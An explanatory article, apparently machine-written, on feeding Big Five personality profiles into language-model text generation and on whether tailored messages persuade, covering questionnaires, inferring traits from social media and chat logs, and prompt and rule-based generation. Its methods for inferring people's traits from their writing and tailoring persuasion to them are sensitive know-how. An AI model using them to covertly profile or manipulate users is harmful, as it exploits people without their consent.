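# Big Five personality traits as inputs to language-model text generation, and their effect on persuasiveness

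## The Big Five, and two ways a text generator can use them

The Big Five are five broad dimensions of personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists measure them with questionnaires. Since about 2022, researchers have given the resulting profiles to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some want an advertisement that will appeal to an extravert, others want a chatbot that sounds like one, and many want to know whether this makes the text more persuasive.

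The traits are easiest to recognise in small habits. Someone high in extraversion starts a conversation with the stranger in the next train seat. An agreeable colleague takes the bad shift so that nobody else has to. A conscientious person files their tax return weeks early, an open person orders a dish they have never heard of, and a person high in neuroticism rereads a short email from their boss, looking for bad news. The traits are a matter of degree, and most people are near the middle. Some questionnaires score neuroticism in reverse, as emotional stability.

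### From trait words to five factors

Psychologists derived the five traits from words in the dictionary rather than from a theory of the mind. They started with the lexical hypothesis, which holds that the differences between people that matter most in daily dealings end up as words. According to John, Naumann and Soto's *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (2008), Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 terms describing people from an unabridged English dictionary in 1936. Raymond Cattell then reduced the about 4,500 terms that named traits to 35 variables, because the statistical methods of the 1940s could not handle more.

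Those statistics start from correlations, which are numbers between −1 and +1 that describe how closely two measurements move together. At +1 they rise together along a straight line, at 0 they have no linear relationship, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose several hundred people rate how talkative, assertive, energetic, orderly and dependable they are. The first three ratings will correlate with one another, and so will the last two, but the correlations between the two groups will be much weaker. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying dimensions that would reproduce the whole table of correlations. In this example, two would be enough. The researchers still have to name the dimensions, because the analysis only produces groupings.

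In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed data from eight samples and found "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence." Goldberg's personal history of the field, *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (1993), describes how John Digman became convinced that there were at least ten factors, then found clerical errors in two of Cattell's tables and saw that the studies agreed only when he extracted five. Goldberg himself had preferred a three-factor model, but he found the same five factors when he later had people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives. He chose the word "big" to mean broad, because each dimension summarises many narrower traits. The model's supporters do not claim that personality has only five parts.

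The Big Five's dictionary origin is relevant to language models, which learn from the same vocabulary. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) extracted similarities between trait adjectives from language models instead of surveys. The first three factors matched the survey factors well (0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match), but neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently. The models of that time had learned part of the structure just from how people use the words.

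### What a questionnaire score means

People who take the University of Texas' *Ten-Item Personality Inventory* (TIPI) rate ten pairs of adjectives, two for each trait, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). The extraversion pairs are "extraverted, enthusiastic" and "reserved, quiet". The second pair describes low extraversion, so the scorer reverses its rating. In the worked example on the scoring page, *Ten Item Personality Measure (TIPI)*, a participant rates the pairs 5 and 2. The 2 becomes a 6, and averaging it with the 5 gives an extraversion score of 5.5.

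The Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2) is longer, with 60 short phrases, twelve for each trait, that people rate from 1 to 5 (Soto and John, 2017, *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*). Some people agree with nearly any statement, so half of the phrases for each trait describe its opposite, which cancels out their extra agreement. Each trait also splits into three narrower facets. Extraversion, for instance, consists of sociability, assertiveness and energy level, so two people with the same overall score can differ in how sociable or assertive they are.

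A score of 5.5, or of 4.0, means little until one knows how other people score. That takes an average and a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average. Among 1,000 people whom Soto and John surveyed online, extraversion averaged 3.23 with a standard deviation of 0.80. Someone who scores 4.03 is therefore one standard deviation above the average, and if the scores follow a bell curve, about 84 in 100 people score lower. Researchers often convert scores in this way:

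z = (score − group average) / standard deviation

Whether a score counts as high depends on the comparison group. An openness score of 3.92 was exactly average in the online sample, but it would be 0.4 standard deviations above average in Soto and John's student sample, where the average was 3.66 and the standard deviation 0.64. A generator that receives only the phrase "high in openness" has no information about which group is meant.

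Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. One form, internal consistency, is how closely responses to a trait's items agree, usually measured by a coefficient called alpha that approaches 1 for a very consistent scale. The BFI-2 traits had alphas between 0.83 and 0.90 in the online sample. The other common form is the correlation between scores on two occasions. For 110 students who retook the BFI-2 after eight weeks, these correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.84. Short forms are less reliable. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* recommends the full 60 items over the 30- and 15-item versions for most studies, and the TIPI's developers describe it as somewhat inferior to standard questionnaires but useful when time is short. In a persuasion experiment, if noise in the scores misclassifies some introverts as extraverts, those people receive the wrong message, and a real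 benefit from tailoring will look smaller than it is.

A reliable self-rating can still differ from how others see the person. Soto and John compared 184 people's self-ratings with ratings from peers who knew them. The two correlated at 0.69 for extraversion, which is easy to observe, but only at 0.42 for openness.

### Generating text under a condition

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be pieces of words.) The program picks one according to those odds, adds it to the text and repeats. Everything in the instructions counts among "the words so far", and that is how a personality profile can affect the result. The standard notation is

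p(text | task, profile)

where the upright bar means "given". It stands for the probability of a particular text, given this task and this profile. The model builds the whole out of single steps:

p(text | task, profile) = p(word 1 | task, profile) × p(word 2 | word 1, task, profile) × …

A phone advertisement might begin "This weekend, take it to the". Without a personality profile, the model might give "beach" a 20 per cent probability of coming next, "party" 5 per cent and "garden" 3 per cent (these numbers are invented). Adding to the instructions that the buyer is outgoing might raise "party" to 25 per cent, while describing the buyer as quiet might put "garden" ahead of "party". The profile shifts the probabilities at each step, and over a hundred words these small shifts add up to a noticeably different text.

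Running the same instructions a second time will usually produce a different advertisement, perhaps a better one. If an experimenter generates one extraverted and one introverted advertisement and shows the same pair to every participant, the results reflect those two particular advertisements at least as much as they reflect extraversion.

The simplest way to supply the condition is to write it in the model's instructions. Researchers can also train a model to respond to a personality setting, or alter its internal activations while it writes. The profile may come from a person's online activity instead of a questionnaire. The notation covers all these cases.

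### Writing for a reader and writing as a speaker

The notation doesn't show whose profile it is. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, where it belongs to the user.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to write text matched to the reader's personality. One of their prompts was "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". The adjectives came from the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI). For low agreeableness, they replaced the TIPI's "quarrelsome" with "competitive", because few people would like an ad aimed at quarrelsome people.

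Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, studied the speaker's personality. They placed a sentence such as "I am always the life of the party" in front of questionnaire items and recorded how two early models, BERT and GPT-2, completed them. The models' trait scores tended to shift in the direction of the added sentence, and the correlation between expected and observed shifts was 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2. The study did not consider anyone's preferences. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) also concerns the speaker's personality, and examines how the personality in a chatbot's language affects the people who talk to it.

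An invented advertisement makes the difference plain. Here is the version with no profile:

> The town library now stays open until ten on weekdays. Entry is free. There is a long shared table downstairs and a silent reading room upstairs.

Rewritten for an extraverted reader, it might become:

> Round up your friends after work. The library has a long shared table downstairs, stays open until ten on weekdays, and is free to enter.

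And in the voice of an extraverted speaker:

> Big news, everybody! We're open until TEN every weekday now, it's free, and I can't wait to see you all! Shared table downstairs, silent room upstairs, take your pick!

The version for an extraverted reader is quite calm. It puts forward the feature that a sociable person would care about. The speaker's version is loud from start to finish but favours neither room. A generator can also combine an extraverted speaker with an introverted reader:

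> Oh, you are going to love this! There's a silent reading room upstairs, it's free, it's open until ten on weekdays, and not one person will talk to you! Not even me!

The phrase "an extraverted ad" could describe any of these three rewrites, which leads people to confuse the two uses and can lead them to misread the evidence. If introverts dislike the loud version, that is a finding about voice, and it doesn't show whether they respond to an advertisement that leads with the silent room. Some people may well prefer a speaker who resembles them, but that hypothesis needs testing and can't be assumed from the word "matching".

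### What counts as persuasion

Experimenters measure the effect of such texts in several ways. The easiest is to ask readers how convincing a message seems to them, a measure called perceived persuasiveness. In the first experiment by Matz and colleagues, participants saw two advertisements side by side, one for each end of a trait, and marked on 11-point scales which worked better for them. This comparison avoids the problem that some people give everything high marks, but a reader can clearly prefer one advertisement even when neither would persuade them to buy a phone.

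Attitude change is the shift in what people think about the subject itself, such as their support for a policy. Researchers typically ask people's views before and after the message and compare the shift with that of a control group. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results), found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of a message and attitudes across 40 cases. But such a correlation can arise simply because some readers are easily impressed, rate every message highly and also change their minds more. It would then hold among the readers of each advertisement without showing which advertisement changes more minds, which is what we need to know to compare tailored and untailored text.

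With products, researchers often ask for stated willingness to pay, the highest price a person says they would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies and found that stated amounts exceeded real ones by 21 per cent on average, with a larger gap for expensive products. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, another review, reports stated amounts averaging 3.2 times the actual ones, with enormous variation between studies. To measure real amounts, an experimenter can ask participants to name a price and then draw one at random. Anyone whose stated price is at least as high as the draw must buy at the drawn price, so participants do best by stating the most they would really pay. Researchers can still rank messages correctly from hypothetical answers if people exaggerate in equal proportion after every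 message, but they may not.

Observed behaviour is what people do, such as buying, donating or signing. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured it alongside attitudes in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants talked with a model that tried to persuade them to support a real petition, and the researchers counted them as signers only if they entered their name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. How much a version of the chatbot changed attitudes was only weakly related to how much it raised signing. The two effects correlated at 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and at 0.18 across the eight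 persuasion strategies of the second. Of those eight strategies, instructing the model to give a lot of information about the issue changed attitudes the most and raised signing the least.

The two sets have only fifteen and eight points, and a true correlation of 0.5 could easily go undetected in the first. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the outcomes would diverge. In an exploratory analysis, most of the attitude change came from people who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already had. An opponent who becomes lukewarm has changed their mind a good deal but will not sign anything, whereas a supporter may need only a prompt to sign, with no change in attitude.

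The two outcomes sometimes agree. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with professional fundraisers from a British firm and found that AI's advantage on attitudes extended to real donations. For the donation test, however, the researchers told the model, Claude Opus 4.6, to follow a strategy they had chosen for raising money, which was to give information about what a gift would achieve.

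## Turning a person's profile into an input for the generator

In one experiment by Matz and colleagues, the prompt described the reader only as "disorganized and careless". To arrive at that phrase, the researchers obtained the person's trait scores, compared them with other people's, chose one trait to write for, and converted its score into a level such as "low" or "high".

### Questionnaire scores and inferred scores

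The scores in that experiment came from a questionnaire, a 30-item version of the BFI-2. Matz and colleagues invited back people who had completed it in their earlier studies, six to nine months before, and had them complete it again after rating the new advertisements. The old and new scores correlated at 0.88 on average, so a questionnaire result is still a good guide half a year later.

Advertisers seldom have questionnaire results for the people they want to reach. They may have records of what those people liked or wrote online, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to infer traits from such records. Researchers usually judge these inferences by how closely they correlate with people's questionnaire scores. Early systems were statistical models trained on data from people who had supplied both their online records and a completed questionnaire. A 2015 study found that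 300 Facebook Likes were enough to infer someone's personality more accurately than their spouse could, according to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024).

Researchers can use a language model to infer a person's traits without training it for the task. They paste the person's posts into the prompt and ask for five ratings, a method called zero-shot inference because the prompt contains no scored examples. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, tested this on Facebook status updates with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The inferred scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with self-reports, about the same as scores from models trained for the task. The inferences were more accurate for women and for younger people on several traits.

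Newer models did no better in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025). The study gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook posts from 1,214 Italians, repeated every request ten times and averaged the answers. The averages correlated with self-reports at 0.23 for extraversion, 0.20 for openness and between 0.13 and 0.17 for the other three traits. The correlations are low partly because the self-reports came from a ten-item questionnaire, the TIPI, whose two openness items had an alpha of only 0.42. Dividing a correlation by the square root of alpha estimates what it would have been with a perfectly reliable questionnaire. For openness, the result is 0.20/√0.42, or 0.31, the highest of the five corrected correlations.

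The two models' ratings matched each other much more closely than they matched the users' self-ratings. The correlation between the models' averaged ratings ranged from 0.58 for neuroticism to 0.83 for extraversion. Similar ratings from a second model are therefore weak evidence that a profile is right. Both models may be rating how someone comes across on Facebook, which can differ from how that person would fill in a questionnaire.

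Asking users questions seems to help a chatbot infer their personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a GPT-4 chatbot reached an average correlation of 0.44 when instructed to draw out information about personality, but only 0.22 in more natural conversation. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), Matšenas, Lello and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short conversations with each participant, opening with questions such as "Tell me about the last time someone asked you for help or a favor". A separate model then scored the transcripts. Correlations with a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. These figures are very imprecise because there were only 33 participants; the 95 per cent confidence interval for agreeableness runs from about 0.04 to 0.64. Participants rated the chat and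 questionnaire profiles as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, although the two often disagreed, so a user's agreement with a profile is weak evidence that it is accurate.

Most people won't sit through 20 such conversations, but many have a long chat history. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 real ChatGPT chats from 668 people for *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to sort the users into three classes on each trait. For extraversion, accuracy on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44 per cent above the baseline in relative terms, so a baseline of one in three would rise to 48 per cent. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the best accuracy was 61 per cent, that longer histories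 helped and that conscientiousness was hard to infer.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many people are in each class. If 60 per cent of users are "medium", a program that always answers "medium" is right 60 per cent of the time. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) notes that several studies of trait inference do not report this distribution. The chat-log results are also probably a poor guide to what a current model could infer from the same logs, because RoBERTa-base is old and small.

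The most encouraging zero-shot results come from people talking freely about their own lives. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score the Big Five from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as ratings by other people typically do, and averaging the seven models gave the best agreement. The study had just over 160 participants and did not test the models against the participants' own family and friends. The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* opens with the idea that AI may understand you better than close family and friends, but that comparison rests on benchmarks from other research.

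Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, used six more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to score about 15 one-minute diaries from each of 108 people. Each person's diaries came to roughly 1,800 words. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.42 with self-reports. These scores were for psychiatric dimensions such as detachment and disinhibition, so the correlation is only a rough guide to accuracy on the Big Five.

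More text does not guarantee a better result. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, October 2026) reported on 518 interviews that averaged almost 3,000 words. Zero-shot ratings by GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, correlated with self-reports at between −0.09 and 0.16. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, training it further on 80 per cent of the interviews and the matching scores. On the remaining interviews, its predictions correlated with self-reports at about 0.70 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but the correlation for openness stayed slightly below zero. For extraversion, the correlation was 0.39 in one training run and 0.17 in another with identical settings.

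The short, noisy questionnaire can't be the main reason for the near-zero results, since the fine-tuned model did well on the same conscientiousness scores. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* likewise found that zero-shot scoring performed worst and that agreement rose as the researchers customised their models more. Still, the 0.70 may not carry over to new people. The interviews came from five groups, including firefighters, multiple sclerosis patients and first-year students, who answered partly different questions. If the groups differed in average conscientiousness, a model could do well by recognising a firefighter and predicting the typical firefighter's score.

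A general-purpose language model without special training can realistically reach a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 with social media posts. About 0.4 seems attainable when people have talked about themselves at some length.

### Comparing the scores with a norm group

Whatever their origin, scores need a comparison group. Matz and colleagues turned each participant's scores into percentiles, using the averages and standard deviations of everyone in their first three studies. For scores that follow a bell curve, the conversion is

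percentile = 100 × Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the standardized score z. An average person is at the 50th percentile.

Ding and Pan (2016), in *Personalized Emphasis Framing for Persuasive Message Generation*, ranked people instead of assuming that trait scores follow a bell curve. They surveyed 836 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and converted each worker's rank to a score from 0 to 1. Workers could take part only if they had submitted more than 5,000 tasks and had an acceptance rate above 95 per cent. People with that record are probably more conscientious than most, so a worker in the bottom third of this group for conscientiousness could be average in the general population.

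Questionnaire norms are unsuitable for interpreting scores inferred by a model. In the study by Marengo and colleagues, both models rated the Facebook users as much less agreeable and conscientious than the users rated themselves, and as somewhat more extraverted. Questionnaire norms would therefore class far too many of these users as low in conscientiousness. The average error for that trait was 2.01 points on a seven-point scale, hardly better than the 2.05 points for random guesses.

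Inferred trait scores can correlate well with questionnaire scores and still be too high or too low on average, because adding ten points to everybody's score leaves the correlation unchanged. In the conversations that Matšenas and colleagues ran, extraversion had the highest correlation of the five traits, yet its average level differed between chat and questionnaire. Comparing inferred scores with other inferred scores, from the same model and the same kind of text, removes a constant bias but doesn't correct errors in how the model ranks people.

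### Choosing a trait and cutting it into levels

Before looking at anyone's profile, Matz and colleagues excluded neuroticism, because they expected messages for emotionally stable people to appeal to everybody, and agreeableness, because matching to it had not worked in their earlier experiments. For each person, they then picked whichever of the other three traits had a percentile furthest above or below 50.

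In their example, a participant is at the 40th percentile for openness, the 70th for extraversion and the 15th for conscientiousness. The rule selects conscientiousness because it is farthest from the 50th percentile. Percentiles up to 33 count as low, those from 66 up as high, and those in between as medium, so the participant is labelled "low conscientiousness". GPT-3.5 Turbo received the trait's name in the prompt for a trip to Rome and the adjectives "disorganized and careless" in the prompt for a pair of sneakers.

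This person is also extraverted, since 70 is above the cut-off for "high", but the advertisement will not reflect that. Matz and colleagues accepted this loss because ChatGPT had handled fuller profiles clumsily in their pre-tests. The label also doesn't show how extreme the person is. A reader at the 33rd percentile gets the same instruction as one at the 15th, but a different instruction from one at the 34th.

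"Low" and "high" also start closer to the average than the words suggest. The 33rd percentile is only 0.44 standard deviations below the average. In Soto and John's online sample, where extraversion averaged 3.23 on a five-point scale, "low" would start at about 2.9 and "high" at about 3.6.

With three traits to choose from, nearly everyone is low or high on at least one. In the experiment, only 10 of the 297 participants were medium on all three, which is close to the number expected by chance. If the traits are independent and each has a 33 per cent probability of being medium, all three will be medium in 0.33³ of cases, or 3.6 per cent, which is about 11 people out of 297.

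The most unusual trait is also not necessarily the most useful one. A person can be exceptionally disorganised without this affecting which sneakers they like. In the earlier experiments, matching worked more consistently for extraversion than for conscientiousness, so the rule may well have selected the less useful trait for the participant in the example.

Researchers don't have to cut the scores at all. Simchon and colleagues scored both readers and political advertisements on openness and used the distance between them:

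mismatch = |z(reader's openness) − z(advertisement's openness)|

A reader one standard deviation above the average and an advertisement half a standard deviation below it have a mismatch of 1.5. The researchers originally planned to sort the advertisements into two classes instead, and they report that this analysis leads to broadly the same conclusions.

Ding and Pan kept whole profiles, each with five personality scores and five scores for personal values. They compared people by cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers have similar proportions. This method preserves combinations of traits, but applying it directly to scores between 0 and 1 makes a person who scores 0.2 on every trait identical to one who scores 0.8 on every trait.

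Some generators can also use numerical trait scores directly. *PsychAdapter*, a specially trained system, takes a decimal number for each trait, with 0 as the average, so a developer could enter different values for readers at the 15th and 33rd percentiles.

### What inference error costs

Suppose that an experiment with questionnaire scores finds a standardized matching slope of 0.20. This means that for every standard deviation of extraversion, readers' preference for the extraverted advertisement over the introverted one rises by 0.20 standard deviations. An advertiser then uses the same advertisements with inferred scores that correlate with the questionnaire at 0.4. The slope shrinks to

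0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08

People whose inferred extraversion is one standard deviation above the average are, on average, only 0.4 standard deviations above it on the questionnaire. A slope measured against inferred scores would therefore be about 0.4 times as large as one measured against questionnaire scores. Detecting it would take about six times as many participants, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the effect.

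This calculation assumes that the relationships are linear and that the inferred score is related to the reader's reaction only through the measured trait. The second assumption could easily be false, since a person's posts also contain clues to their interests and income, which might make the inferred profile more useful than its correlation suggests. The calculation also treats the questionnaire score as the trait itself. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.83, its noise has weakened both starting figures, and the slope for inferred scores would be 0.08/0.83, or about 0.10.

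One can also ask how often the inference puts someone on the correct side of the median, that is, in the correct half of the population. This requires a further assumption, that inferred and measured scores follow a bivariate normal distribution. Each set of scores then forms a bell curve, and a plot of one against the other is an elliptical cloud. For a correlation r,

chance of the correct side = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

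With r = 0.4 this is 0.5 + 0.4115/3.1416, or 63 per cent, where a coin toss would achieve 50.

The formula comes from geometry. Two such scores behave like the positions of one random point along two lines that cross at an angle whose cosine is r. The crossing marks the average on both lines, and the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from it. The share of directions that put the point above average on one line and below average on the other equals the angle divided by 180 degrees. For r = 0.4, the angle is 66.4 degrees, so the two scores fall on opposite sides of their averages 37 per cent of the time.

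The table applies both calculations to correlations from the studies above, starting each time from a slope of 0.20.

| Source of the profile | Correlation with questionnaire | Remaining slope | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts, extraversion (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.23 | 0.05 | 57% |
| Facebook posts, average of five traits (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.29 | 0.06 | 59% |
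| Worked example | 0.40 | 0.08 | 63% |
| Guided conversations, extraversion (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 70% |
| Questionnaire from six to nine months earlier | 0.88 | 0.18 | 84% |

Even with the old questionnaire, about one person in six lands on the wrong side of the middle, mostly people close to it, for whom the error matters little. Labelling a high scorer "low", or the reverse, is more serious. If inferred scores correlate at 0.4 with questionnaire scores, and cut-offs divide people into equal thirds, about half of the people labelled "low" are in the bottom third on the questionnaire, 32 per cent are in the middle third, and 18 per cent are in the top third. The last group would get a message written for people at the other end of the trait.

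The participant at the 15th percentile for conscientiousness had filled in a questionnaire. If that percentile had instead been inferred by a method whose scores correlate at 0.4 with questionnaire scores, the best estimate of the questionnaire score would be the 34th percentile, just inside "medium". A cautious system could multiply every standardized inferred score by 0.4 before applying the cut-offs. Only about 29 per cent of people would then count as low or high on a given trait, instead of two thirds, and many of the others would get an untailored message.

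## Setting personality through writing rules and prompts

Turning a profile such as "high extraversion" into a recommendation requires decisions about how long the text will be, which facts it will mention and whether it needs an exclamation mark. Researchers used to write these decisions down as rules, but when they prompt a language model, they leave most of them to the model.

### One restaurant, two personalities

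PERSONAGE (Mairesse and Walker, 2007) is a program that generates text about New York restaurants in the voice of an introvert or an extravert. It takes facts from a restaurant database and builds sentences from hand-written templates with 29 adjustable settings, rather than using a language model. Mairesse and Walker based the settings on studies of how people talk and write, which had found, for instance, that extraverts say more and use more positive words. These studies mostly counted words, so turning their findings into settings took some guesswork. An extravert's higher word count could come from mentioning more facts or from repeating the same ones, and the program has separate settings for the two.

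In *Towards Personality-Based User Adaptation* (2010), Mairesse and Walker extended the program to all five traits and 67 settings. Most settings run from 0 to 1, and the rules for a trait push them towards one end or the other. The program adds some random variation each time so that neurotic speakers don't all hesitate in the same places.

The program's introverted recommendation of the restaurant Amy's Bread was "Amy's Bread's price is 12 dollars. It isn't as bad as the others." The extraverted version is about twice as long. The table shows the decisions that produced each version.

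| Decision | Low extraversion | High extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts to include | Price | Price, food and service |
| Whether to restate a fact | No | Yes, "it's cheap" follows the price |
| How to word the recommendation | "It isn't as bad as the others" | "I am sure you would like Amy's Bread" |
| Where to put the recommendation | At the end | At the start |
| How to present the facts | One short sentence | One long sentence, joined by commas and "and" |
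| Which conversational markers to insert | None | "Basically" and "you know" |

The program also chooses between synonyms by how long and how common they are. The extraverted settings favour short, common words, such as "cheap" over "inexpensive".

Three judges, researchers in psychology, history and anthropology, read the texts as if a friend had said them and rated the friend's personality with the TIPI. They gave the introverted version of Amy's Bread 2.50 out of 7 for extraversion and the extraverted version 6.50. Across 40 texts of each kind, the averages were 2.96 for the introverted texts and 5.98 for the extraverted ones. Two judges rated texts for the other four traits. Over all five traits, 85 per cent of the texts were rated in the intended half of the scale, compared with no more than 50 per cent expected by chance.

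The program conveyed some personalities less reliably than others. Only 60 per cent of the texts meant to show low conscientiousness came across that way, and 55 per cent of those meant to show high openness. The judges also rated the low-conscientiousness texts only 3.33 out of 7 for naturalness, against 5.78 for the extraverted ones.

To find out which decisions mattered, Mairesse and Walker had the judges rate another 320 texts generated with random settings. Exclamation marks were the best sign of extraversion, with a correlation of 0.34. Agreeableness depended more on which facts were included. The more negative facts a text contained about the restaurants, the less agreeable the speaker seemed (−0.53, the strongest correlation for any trait). Some rules were wrong for this task. For example, research on blogs had linked words like "pal" to low conscientiousness, but the judges associated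 them with high conscientiousness.

These rules cover only the two ends of each trait. For levels in between, Mairesse and Walker generated many random versions and trained a statistical model to predict how extraverted each would seem. The program could then select the version closest to a target. The model's predictions correlated at 0.59 with the judges' average ratings.

With hand-written rules, a researcher can trace every "you know" in the generated text to a setting. But somebody has to write the rules and templates, and PERSONAGE's templates cover only restaurants. Mairesse and Walker argued in *Controlling User Perceptions of Linguistic Style* that generators would probably need statistical methods to produce the range of variation found in human dialogue.

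### Choosing content and choosing style

The introverted recommendation leaves out the good food and the friendly servers. If people prefer the extraverted one, they may like its tone, or they may just want to know about the food. PERSONAGE changes the content of a message, meaning the facts it mentions, together with its style, meaning how it puts them. The two can vary separately, as in these invented lines about a car:

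| | Plain style | Lively style |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | It uses very little fuel. | Wave at the petrol station as you drive past! |
| Safety | It did well in crash tests. | Relax! It sailed through its crash tests! |

In personalized emphasis framing, Ding and Pan varied only which feature of a car an advertisement emphasised. They wanted to predict from a reader's traits which of eight features to choose: safety, fuel economy, quality, style, price, luxury, performance or durability.

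Ordinary people were bad at tailoring messages to a reader's profile. Ding and Pan showed online workers a stranger's profile and asked them to pick one feature and write a message about it. Other workers then saw two of these messages, one written for a profile like their own and one for the opposite profile. Of 145 readers, 77 preferred the message for someone like them and 68 preferred the other, about what chance would produce.

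The researchers therefore asked 594 people to rank the eight features by importance, and looked for links between these rankings and people's Big Five traits and five basic values, such as self-enhancement (a desire for status and success). The values were much more useful than the traits. Seven of the 40 possible links between values and features were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with one of 40 for the Big Five. Chance alone would produce about two in each set. People high in self-enhancement cared more about luxury, and people who valued the welfare of others and of nature cared more about fuel economy and less about style.

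Ding and Pan combined these links with facts about the car, so that an ad would not promote the safety of an unsafe car. In their example, the program has to choose three features. The car is excellent on fuel economy and luxury, so these take two of the places regardless of the reader's traits. Price, safety, quality and durability are all average, so the program uses the reader's traits to choose among them. It predicts that this reader would rank price at 2.2 and safety at 2.5, where a lower number means more important. Because the two are close, it applies an extra rule drawn from a group of people with similar traits, which is that those high in both extraversion and neuroticism tend to find safety important. This reader is high in both, so safety improves to 2.0 and takes the third place.

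To test the program, the researchers had 38 people choose features to emphasise for ten cars. The program's first choice matched theirs 62 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a baseline that used only the car's ratings and broke ties at random. For the top three features, the overlap was 87 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the baseline.

The gain may have little to do with personality, because a program trained on 594 rankings could also have learned which features are popular with everyone, and the baseline had no such information. The researchers also tried several threshold settings and reported the best, which probably overstates the program's performance. The test measured agreement with people's own choices, so it doesn't show that anyone would find the resulting advertisement more persuasive.

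### What a prompt leaves to the model

A language model chooses content and style together, and most prompts specify only a little of either. The shortest kind of prompt just names the trait, as in this invented example:

> Write a smartwatch advertisement for a reader high in openness.

Here the model has to infer what "openness" means. In everyday English an open person is frank, while in the Big Five they are curious and imaginative. Even in the Big Five sense, the trait is broad. Some open people love abstract ideas but never visit galleries, and the label doesn't show whether this reader is one of them.

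A prompt can describe a trait more specifically by using adjectives from a questionnaire. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to write smartwatch advertisements in Chinese, one for "people who are open to new experiences and artistic" and another for people who are "down-to-earth and traditional". These adjectives were inspired by the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI), which uses the pairs "open to new experiences, complex" and "conventional, uncreative". The prompt for high openness therefore adds "artistic", which is not in the TIPI item.

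The model adapted the advertisements to each audience. In English translation, the one for open people describes the watch as "a timepiece of art" and includes little about what it does, while the one for traditional people offers "one-tap access to health data, calls, and payments". Readers may therefore prefer the second advertisement because they are traditional or because they want to know what the watch can do.

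Xu and colleagues suggest that the adjectives work mainly as cues for style. Given "artistic", the model produces stock phrases about art but no reason why an artistic person would want this particular product. This explanation fits the advertisements, but the researchers did not test it directly. A newer model might reason better about what such a person wants. In later experiments, they used semantic anchoring, listing in the prompt the functions that every version had to mention.

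Another way to keep the facts steadier is to define the trait and ask the model to rewrite an existing text. An invented example:

> Openness is a liking for new ideas, art and unfamiliar experiences. Rewrite the advertisement below for someone who scores high in openness.

The definition reduces the risk that the model will misunderstand the trait, and the original supplies the facts, but it is unclear how far the rewrite may depart from them. A rewrite could simply change "useful" to "inventive", or it could replace the text about the heart-rate monitor with a paragraph on customisable watch faces. The amount of change also depends on the original. If it is already plain and practical, the version for traditional readers may barely differ from it, while the version for open readers has to change a great deal.

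The prompts that Xu and colleagues used also gave the model a role and told it to keep the profile out of sight. Shortened and paraphrased, one of them reads:

> You are a senior advertising specialist. Write a smartwatch advertisement for people who are down-to-earth and traditional. Let their personality guide your arguments and tone, but never mention it.

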